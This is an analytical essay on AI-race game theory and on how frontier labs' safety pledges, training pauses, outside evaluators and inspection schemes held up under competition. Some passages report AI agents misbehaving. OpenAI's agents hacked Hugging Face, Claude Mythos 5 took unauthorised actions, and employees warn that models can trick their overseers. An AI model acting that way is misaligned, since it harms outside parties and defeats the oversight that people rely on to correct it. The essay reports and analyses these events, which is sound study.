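Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. When *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, the safety level is *µ*/*ne*, so five teams with *µ* and *e* both equal to 1 face an 80% chance of disaster.

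Extra information also increases the danger. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team cuts corners on safety to compensate if it knows it is weak, or to stay in front if it knows a rival is close behind. The last row is an exception, because teams that know everything are safer there than teams that know only their own capability. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%. In that case only weak teams take risks,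 and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

Armstrong and colleagues always value a disaster at 0, so they do not directly examine the effect of a worse one, but their scale implies that it can make teams more careful. Suppose a team values its own victory at 1 and its rival's at 0, and the value of a disaster falls from 0 to −1. The rival's victory is now halfway between the best and worst outcomes, so enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. When nobody knows any team's capability and *µ* is 1, this reduces the chance of disaster from 50% to zero.

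### Why a larger disaster might change nothing

Tan reaches the opposite conclusion with a game between two players, a leader that deploys AGI first and a follower that does not. The AGI is worth *V* and works safely with probability *π*. If it goes wrong, each player loses *D*, whoever built it. Deploying costs *I*. When the winner takes everything, the players can expect:

- Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
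- Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster takes the same amount from both, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *V* is 25, *π* is 80%, *I* is 10 and *D* is 100. The leader can expect to lose 10 and the follower 20, so each player wants to lead despite the expected loss. If *D* rises to 1,000, the leader can expect to lose 190 and the follower 200, so leading is still better by 10.

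Tan calls the range of prizes in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 12.5 to 37.5 when *D* is 100, and from 12.5 to 262.5 when *D* is 1,000. The larger disaster does not make the players more willing to deploy, but it means they deploy at an expected loss over a much wider range of prizes. If each player also thinks its own system is safer, the danger no longer cancels out, and it gives both players another reason to hurry.

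Tan contrasts an AI race with nuclear war. A country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the more destructive a nuclear war would be, the less attractive it is to start one. But a player that holds back in an AI race may suffer the disaster anyway. Tan therefore predicts that "warning shots", disasters too small to end civilisation, will not slow the race. Anthropic's pause of a few weeks in 2026, after two incidents, counts slightly against that prediction, although a company may not lose its lead by pausing so briefly.

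What the comparison leaves out is a world in which nobody deploys. Let *q* be the chance that the rival will hold back too, count a world without deployment as 0, and assume that a player who deploys now gets there first. A player who waits then suffers the disaster only if the rival goes ahead, so deploying is better only if

*πV − I > q × (1 − π)D*

The danger has no effect if *q* is zero, as Tan found, but for any *q* above zero, a large enough danger outweighs the prize. In the example with *D* at 100, a player should wait if it sees more than a 50% chance that its rival will wait. With *D* at 1,000, any chance above 5% is enough.

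Tan argues that once a race is under way, the rival's acceleration is the default, which amounts to setting *q* at zero. This depends on how the rival behaves, and whether China is racing at all is disputed. Tan accepts that danger would matter again if inspections showed that the rival could not deploy for a long time, since the leader could then wait safely. That effect might not last, because a player whose inspectors reported that its rival was about to finish could rush out an unsafe system.

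### Why a large enough disaster might stop both sides

Roussel and colleagues consider two states that each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A state that pauses focuses on safety for a while and can still win, without that risk. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, and in a catastrophe each state loses *C*, which can be greater than 1.

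The result also depends on how far ahead one state is and on how predictable the technology is. For two equal states, with *W* at 1 (so that defeat is worth 0) and the lowest uncertainty level the paper maps, a racing state beats a pausing one 82% of the time. By the paper's formulas, a state whose rival pauses does better to pause too if *C* is above 1.6. If the rival races, *C* must be above 8.9 for pausing to be better, meaning that a catastrophe is almost nine times as far below defeat as victory is above it.

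These thresholds produce four cases, which the paper calls worlds. The last column is for a frontrunner that would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

| World | What the states do | Equal states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
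| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

The Trust scenario is a stag hunt, in which each side does best by being careful if the other is careful too. In the Subversion scenario, the frontrunner can be careful because it still wins 62% of the time if it pauses and the laggard races. The laggard would seldom win by being careful, so it races unless a catastrophe would be much worse than losing.

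Greater uncertainty about the technology makes pausing more attractive. Doubling that uncertainty lowers the thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then improves a state's chances less.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging. They cite open letters from experts, opinion polls, and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but not that *C* has passed any threshold. *C* measures how much worse a catastrophe would be than defeat, so *C* is zero for an official who thinks defeat would be just as bad. Bessent's remark that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins comes close to that view. Someone who shares it could take the danger of AI very seriously and still be in the world of Preemption.

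### Whether one side's waiting lowers the risk

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show that shared danger can deter a country from speeding up AI development if its rival holds back, but doesn't affect the choice if its rival speeds up. Their report for RAND, an American research organisation, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the other still gets there first with probability *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the shared danger.

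With invented values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B* and 20% for *x*, a country can expect:

| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the baseline | 60 | 36 − *c* |
| Accelerate | 84 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating adds 24 to a country's expected prize but exposes it to a danger of *c*, so a danger above 24 deters it. If the rival accelerates, the country faces that danger whatever it does, and accelerating still adds 24. A danger above 24 therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but a mutual race remains stable however great the danger.

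A country should keep to the baseline if it thinks the chance *q* that its rival will do so is greater than 24/*c*. That threshold is 60% when *c* is 40 and 10% when *c* is 240. Greater danger therefore makes a country more careful, but only if it sees some chance that its rival will be careful too.

The models differ on how much danger remains when only one side holds back. In Tan's model and in Abraham and colleagues' model, the danger is the same as when both sides race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it is lower because the careful side may still win. With two equal states, the risk of catastrophe in that model is 15% if both race and 12.3% if one pauses, so a high enough *C* can stop a state from racing even when it is certain its rival will race. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. With the numbers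 above, a country would do better to hold back even against a racing rival if its own acceleration added more than 24 to the shared cost.

Which assumption is more realistic depends on who pauses, since only a leader's pause holds back the most capable systems. Tan's assumption therefore fits a follower's pause better than a leader's. Even a pause that changes who wins does less good if the loser later builds an unsafe system too. Roussel and colleagues list this possibility among the limits of their model.

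Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study the leader's position more closely in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, dated 12 days after Amodei called for pacing. In their setup, two profit-seeking firms choose at every moment how fast to advance. Safety research also advances, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. While the most capable AI model is ahead of safety research, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any time.

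Suppose that a year of racing adds about 20% to a firm's own profits and takes about 10% off its rival's, that safety advances half as fast as a racing firm, and that the risk of disaster is constant once the leading model is ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give these results:

- If the risk is below 5% a year, the firms race and cannot sustain pacing.
- Between 5% and 10%, racing and pacing are both stable.
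- Above 10%, pacing is stable and a permanent race is not.

If two firms advance only as fast as safety does, instead of racing, each gives up about 5% a year in profit growth, so a joint slowdown is not justified when the danger is below about 5% a year. A firm that slows down alone gives up about 10% a year, because its rival's racing still hurts it. When the danger is above about 10% a year, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because it is safer until the rival catches up.

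In the middle range, the outcome depends on the firms' expectations. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader facing a rival that always races also races, even though it would earn only about 1.5% less by slowing down until the rival caught up. Danger can also become so great that it slows no one. If the leading model is already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

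In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a separate study for RAND, Root (2026) also finds that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation.

The threat of retaliation can also support restraint, but it weakens as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues extend their game to many rounds, and AGI might arrive in any round and end the game. The countries keep to the baseline until one of them accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Suppose *c* is only 10, too little to deter anyone in a single round. In each round before AGI arrives, a country earns 3 if both keep to the baseline, 2 if both accelerate and 4 if it accelerates alone. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, both countries do better to keep to the baseline. If the chance is 50%, each does better to accelerate, because the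 game may end before its rival can retaliate.

### What rivals can see

When rivals can respond to each other, knowing more about each other helps them hold back, because a firm that breaks an agreement has less time to build a lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that rivals who know more about each other usually take more risks, which seems to count against letting outsiders inspect AI companies, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do.

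In the example with two profit-seeking firms, suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys a new model. A firm can then race in secret and keep the lead it builds. If the firms discount future profits at 30% a year and the risk of disaster is 6% a year, they can sustain pacing only if the delay is less than about ten months. If the risk is 9% a year, they can sustain it with a delay of up to about six years. Greater danger therefore allows pacing to survive more secrecy, but mutual racing is still a stable outcome at any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on models before companies release them.

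An earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), has a bleaker result. Two firms race until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. If both see each other's progress perfectly and know that the other is rational, they stop. If their information is very noisy, a firm that stops cannot count on its rival noticing in time to follow, so both may race forever, even though this makes disaster certain.

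The outcome also depends on trust, meaning each firm's confidence that the other is rational. When trust is low, every stable outcome ends in disaster. When it is moderate, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. So firms that cannot see or trust each other may keep racing even when disaster is certain.

### An experiment with paired players

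Real competitors may not calculate as well as those in models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. In every round, players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

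A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything earned in the game, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that players would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that players' general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither. On average, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups.

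The rules may explain part of this, because a single unsafe move carried far less than the maximum risk. In a nine-round game, one unsafe move carried a 10% risk even in the 90% group, and it was enough to beat a rival who always chose Safe. Making that move gave an expected payoff of about 99 points, compared with 59 for also choosing Safe every round and sharing the prize.

Players in the 10% group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which suggests they cared somewhat about the danger. But the researchers added this group later, and about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for nationality and other differences.

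A rival's previous choice was a much better predictor of what a player would do. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. This finding is exploratory: the researchers looked for it after seeing the data, and they warn that it does not establish cause and effect.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players chose Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but the effect was only just significant, and only when the analysis included players' first moves. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed.

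The risk in this experiment was also private, since a loser could not suffer a setback and a rival's recklessness endangered only the rival. The results therefore cannot show whether people ignore a danger they would face whatever they did, as the cancellation effect implies they would. The results fit the idea that competitors respond more to each other than to the size of the danger, at least when the competitors are volunteers playing for a few pounds.

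### Making the first mover pay, or share

A cost that falls only on the player who deploys still affects the decision to deploy, even if shared danger cancels out. Tan therefore proposes that developers put money into escrow or a catastrophe bond before deploying AGI, and lose it if the system turns out to be unsafe. A deposit of 2*D*, the combined loss of both players in a disaster, would make the leader wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together. In the example with *D* at 100, a deposit of 200 raises the prize needed to trigger deployment from 12.5 to 62.5.

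Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller sum can still work. When the prize is 25, going first is better by only 10. A deposit of 50 with a 20% chance of being lost cancels that advantage, and a larger deposit makes waiting better. The deposit only has to be large enough to offset the advantage of going first, not the disaster itself. In the two-country game, similarly, a penalty above 24 on any country that accelerates would make the baseline better whatever the rival did.

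Nobody could collect the money after an extinction either, so Tan wants developers to forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. This rule is easier to enforce, but it deters unsafe deployment only to the extent that certifiers can identify unsafe systems, and the tests of OpenAI's Astra were inconclusive.

Sharing the prize makes second place less bad, which helps even in models where a larger disaster does not. In Tan's example, giving the follower 40% of the value of AGI has the same effect as the deposit of 200. If *D* is 1,000, the follower's share has to be about 49%, and an even split removes any reason to go first. In the game between two countries, raising the second country's payoff from 20 to 60 halves the confidence each needs in the other. For the equal states in Roussel and colleagues' model, cutting the winner's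 advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the thresholds for pausing from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Sharing also reduces enmity between the teams in Armstrong's model.

Both remedies suit companies better than states. A government can make a company pay a deposit before deploying a system, and a court can enforce a contract to share profits. No court could make a state with a decisive strategic advantage hand over 40% of its gains, and a rival that expected the state to refuse would still have a reason to race.

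## Whether firms keep safety commitments under competition

In the experiment with paired players, people were more likely to take a risk if their rival had just taken one. Anthropic hopes for a race to the top, in which companies copy caution in the same way. This requires the first company to keep its safety commitments even when doing so hurts its business, and its rivals to adopt them. Frontier developers have been making such commitments since 2018 and have not always kept them.

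### OpenAI's pledge to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised that if a safety-minded project came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. Keeping this promise could mean giving up the chance to build AGI first. But OpenAI also wrote that it had to stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocating good policy would not be enough.

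The status of the pledge is now unclear. OpenAI still had it on its website in June 2026, and Not For Private Gain, a campaign that scrutinised the company's restructuring, listed it as surviving with the rest of the Charter. But Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI left the pledge out of a new set of principles in April. That month Altman proposed a different remedy for the dangers of a race. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution is to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring.

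OpenAI has continued to compete. According to Basu, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September 2026, when Anthropic was ahead of it in revenue. This does not prove that OpenAI broke its word, because the Charter contains no firm trigger and OpenAI alone decides whether a rival qualifies. But rivals have little reason to rely on a company's promise if nobody can tell when it has been broken.

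Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has also dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings. The new wording closely follows the Charter's one-sentence description of the mission, which never included the word, so the edit is weak evidence about how the company behaves.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a more specific promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards Anthropic had to have in place for different levels of AI capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer quotes the original as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this a "public commitment not to train or deploy"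 models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic had already loosened some details by then. Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short of the letter of the policy in the first year, including finishing a round of tests three days late. It considered the risk minimal, and in the next version it extended the time between assessments from three months to six. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its main security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first released a model under that standard. These changes made the policy easier to follow but kept the promise to pause.

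On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold the company had set for automating AI research, but that it was getting harder to be confident of this. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy containing that threshold with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version now in force, confirms news reports that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. It explains that the old policy committed Anthropic to making its own models acceptably safe "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to its recommendations for the industry.

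Anthropic's remaining unconditional promises are mostly to report on itself. It will publish a risk report every three to six months and set public safety goals, though it describes the goals as "not hard commitments". If it justifies going ahead mainly by the risks other developers' systems already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the decision.

Anthropic has met some of the new goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards, nearly three months before the deadline. A company can meet goals like this without delaying its next model, so meeting them does not show whether it would give up part of its lead.

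### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic blamed a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost quotes a company statement citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

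This is unusually direct evidence of a race to the bottom, because Anthropic itself named competition as the cause. But careless rivals had not yet forced the choice on Anthropic, which wrote that the situation it feared had not arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy also contains promises that depend on competitors. These promises concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

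| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
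| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's two promises to delay apply when it is far ahead or when everyone in the race is careful. Neither applies in a close race in which even one serious competitor is careless, which is when competition puts the most pressure on safety. The leading American companies are only a few months apart, so Anthropic could seldom have clear evidence of a safe lead. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but leaves that to its own judgment.

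Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the policy closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. Some say that employees had repeatedly assured them the policy was binding. Others ask why any company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to change as it learned more, and it did follow its own procedure for changing it. That answers the charge that it broke its rules, but not the complaint that people had relied on the promise. Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop as the time approached when stopping would be expensive, which is when such a promise matters most.

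Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worry that rivals will use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also think it is better for a company to be honest about what it will do than to keep commitments on paper that it won't honour. Both points are reasonable. An honest policy helps rivals and governments predict what Anthropic will do, though they can now predict that it probably won't stop development alone.

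### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. It counts the threshold as met if it observes AI doubling the rate of progress or expects it to. Anthropic said it based the decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the announcement in a securities filing of 10 November and could find no separate one on the company's news or policy pages.

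Five days earlier, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit METR had agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just under the required two. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then. Anthropic had reworded the threshold's definition in April and again on 8 July, a week before the date the figures covered. It may only have been trying to make a difficult concept precise, but a company that can redefine a threshold while approaching it has a lot of control over when it crosses it.

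Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to keep logs of all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically and submit its reports to outside review. It does not commit the company to pause. Version 2.2 also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy without the required safeguards. The two thresholds are defined differently, so nobody can be sure the old policy would have required a pause in November.

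### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

In April 2025, almost a year before Anthropic rewrote its policy, OpenAI made its safeguards conditional on its rivals' conduct. A clause in its Preparedness Framework, which describes how it tests for and guards against severe risks, lets OpenAI relax its requirements after a rival's unsafe release. Before using the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the risks in the world have changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

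This is sensible for some dangers. If terrorists can already use a rival's model to design a weapon, similar help from OpenAI's model may add little to the danger. Loss of control is different because each unsafe system adds another chance of disaster. If two systems each had an independent 5% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escaped would be 9.75%. OpenAI could not honestly say that the second system left the overall risk unchanged, so under a strict reading of the clause, it could not relax its safeguards against loss of control.

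The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is a weak limit, because it lets every other company lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one. Anthropic included a similar exception in its own policy in October 2024, saying it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. So the old policy was more conditional than Anthropic now suggests, and companies may copy each other's exceptions as well as their safeguards.

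### Pauses after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused training for two weeks and, according to Kahn (2026), added security controls. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for longer. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two incidents led to this pause, and that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in one of them.

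These pauses are evidence that companies sometimes slow down despite competition. OpenAI paused for two weeks without any public promise that its rivals would do the same. But both companies acted after their models had caused trouble, and OpenAI may have had a chance to act earlier. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

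The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are poor evidence that one company copied the other. The timing fits, since Anthropic disclosed its pause about two weeks after OpenAI gave details of its own, but each company had just had an alarming incident and might have paused regardless of the other. OpenAI's example may have made it easier for Anthropic to admit to a pause.

### Evaluators as promised and as delivered

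Anthropic announced its first team of embedded evaluators on 15 October, about a month after Amodei and Altman both promised to admit them. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

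Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant power over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. But Anthropic ended up with no veto over METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what was redacted. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, has the lowest of three levels of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

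Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. But Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators, as does OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks it is good that both companies let evaluators in, but that neither gives them full employee-like access, because it is expensive and would expose intellectual property.

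METR's reviews of Anthropic show that a company can give outside evaluators enough access to find fault with it, and let them publish what they find. Under earlier arrangements, METR had already contradicted the company twice. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, METR thought that the public version of the August report understated how much progress had sped up.

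Competition still limited what the public learned. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the company had redacted a lot and made METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. The second reason is a safety argument, since faster rivals would increase the danger, but it would be much weaker if nobody were racing.

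### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
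- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

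Within three weeks of Amodei's promise, five other companies had agreed to let outsiders check their controls. But Amodei had promised a permanent team, whereas an auditor who visits once a year could satisfy the third layer. The companies also signed at the request of a president who had refused to regulate them. And the Accord doesn't limit how fast they may develop AI, so a company could meet every requirement and still race its competitors.

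### Anthropic's steps in November

Anthropic went further on its own at the end of November. It delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, and it had also paused the general release of new frontier models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it used the training delay to move staff to security work and fixed over 18,000 problems in its internal systems. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, except for safety work.

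The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic is presumably holding back partly because its rivals have adopted no wait at all. Even so, Anthropic gave something up by taking these steps, and nothing in its scaling policy clearly required them.

Anthropic's pause in the summer did not stop it for long, since it finished training three unreleased models between July and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times the old rate, a year with six weeks of no progress would still bring as much improvement as 20 months did before.

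Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early on the day of the announcement, so investors did not obviously punish the delay, but one morning's trading is very weak evidence.

According to Common Dreams, AI industry employees kept warning that their companies' newest models were becoming too powerful to control and were developing the ability to "trick" the people overseeing them.

A company that holds back its best model loses revenue, but it can still use the model to build the next one. METR found that unreleased models accounted for much of Anthropic's acceleration. Holding back a release therefore protects the public from misuse but may not slow the race. It also makes the company's progress harder for rivals to see, which could make them less willing to slow down themselves.

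### Who copied whom, and why

If competition caused companies to copy a safety practice, we would expect the first adopters to be those competing most directly for the same researchers and customers. We would expect them to adopt it after losing some of those people because they lacked it, without a new law or public scare that could equally explain the change, and to keep it after the publicity had passed. Amodei describes this mechanism in his account of what he tells new recruits, but nobody outside the companies has published hiring records that would test it.

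The best evidence for a race to the top is the spread of safety policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 of these 20 that had done so. But governments organised the Seoul summit, and Britain had already asked leading companies to publish their policies before its own summit in November 2023. California's SB 53 has since made safety frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. Anthropic's example may have influenced what governments asked for, in which case the race to the top happened through politics instead of the market.

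| Practice | What rivals did | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety policies | At least 11 other companies published one | Requests from governments, then laws |
| Pauses in training | OpenAI and Anthropic both paused | Each had its own incidents |
| Outside evaluators | OpenAI promised them, and four more companies accepted outside audits | Public alarm and pressure from the White House |
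| Delaying training and limiting self-improvement | Google kept releasing models | Too soon to judge |

The use of evaluators spread too quickly for hiring to be the main cause. OpenAI followed Anthropic after the summer's hacks and Coxon's widely read resignation, but before many researchers could have turned down a job over the issue. Altman may still have worried about looking worse than Anthropic, which would be a kind of competition over reputation, and public alarm would explain why it suddenly mattered.

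There is little sign so far that other firms are copying Amodei on speed. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, although it had said in September that it was seeing early signs of self-improvement. Google had not slowed its releases after Amodei's call in September, but these four don't show that it rejected his example, because they came out before he announced his November steps.

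Companies have copied practices that let outsiders learn more about them far more readily than practices that would make them stop. Competition would produce roughly this pattern, since publishing a report or working with an evaluator sets a company back much less than losing its lead. The pattern suggests a limited race to the top in openness and testing. The record on binding promises to stop looks more like a race to the bottom, because Anthropic gave up its own promise and cited competitors as the reason.

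In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it still paused training in the summer and delayed it again in November. A voluntary pause can reduce danger as much as a promised one, but Anthropic can end it at any time, so a rival deciding whether to slow down cannot count on Anthropic's restraint next year.

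## Whether rival states can bind each other

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because no law held the company to it. Congress could make such pledges binding on American companies, but no institution has that power over the American and Chinese governments. A treaty between them would last only while each expected the other to notice cheating and respond before the cheater gained an advantage. Governments that distrust each other would mostly have to rely on inspections to tell whether the other side was complying.

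Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that rivals often fail to agree on arms control because inspectors would have to see so much that the inspected state would become less secure. An inspector with enough access to a Chinese AI model to confirm that it complied with a treaty might also be able to steal it.

### What inspectors would have to check

Inspectors enforcing a limit on frontier AI would need to know who owns the chips, where the chips are, what they are computing, and how much of the research to build better AI systems is done by AI itself.

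| What to check | Checks that exist | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export licences and company sales figures | A shared register, and chips that report their location |
| Data centres | Satellite images, building permits and spying | Declarations that foreign inspectors confirm on site |
| Large training runs | Spying, but no agreed checks between states | Monitoring devices on chips and cables |
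| AI that improves AI | Whistleblowers, and evaluators inside a few companies | Interviews with researchers and records of how companies use their own models |

Chips are the natural place to start monitoring, because very few factories can make the best ones and a frontier model needs a great many. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second during training. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size would take 30,000 H100s about three months and use around 40 megawatts of electricity, enough for some 30,000 American homes. Satellites can spot a building that uses so much power, but they cannot show what its computers are doing.

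Existing records of who has the chips are poor. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s in one place, they could finish the same training run in three weeks. A register that covered nearly every chip could still miss enough of them for a training run of that size.

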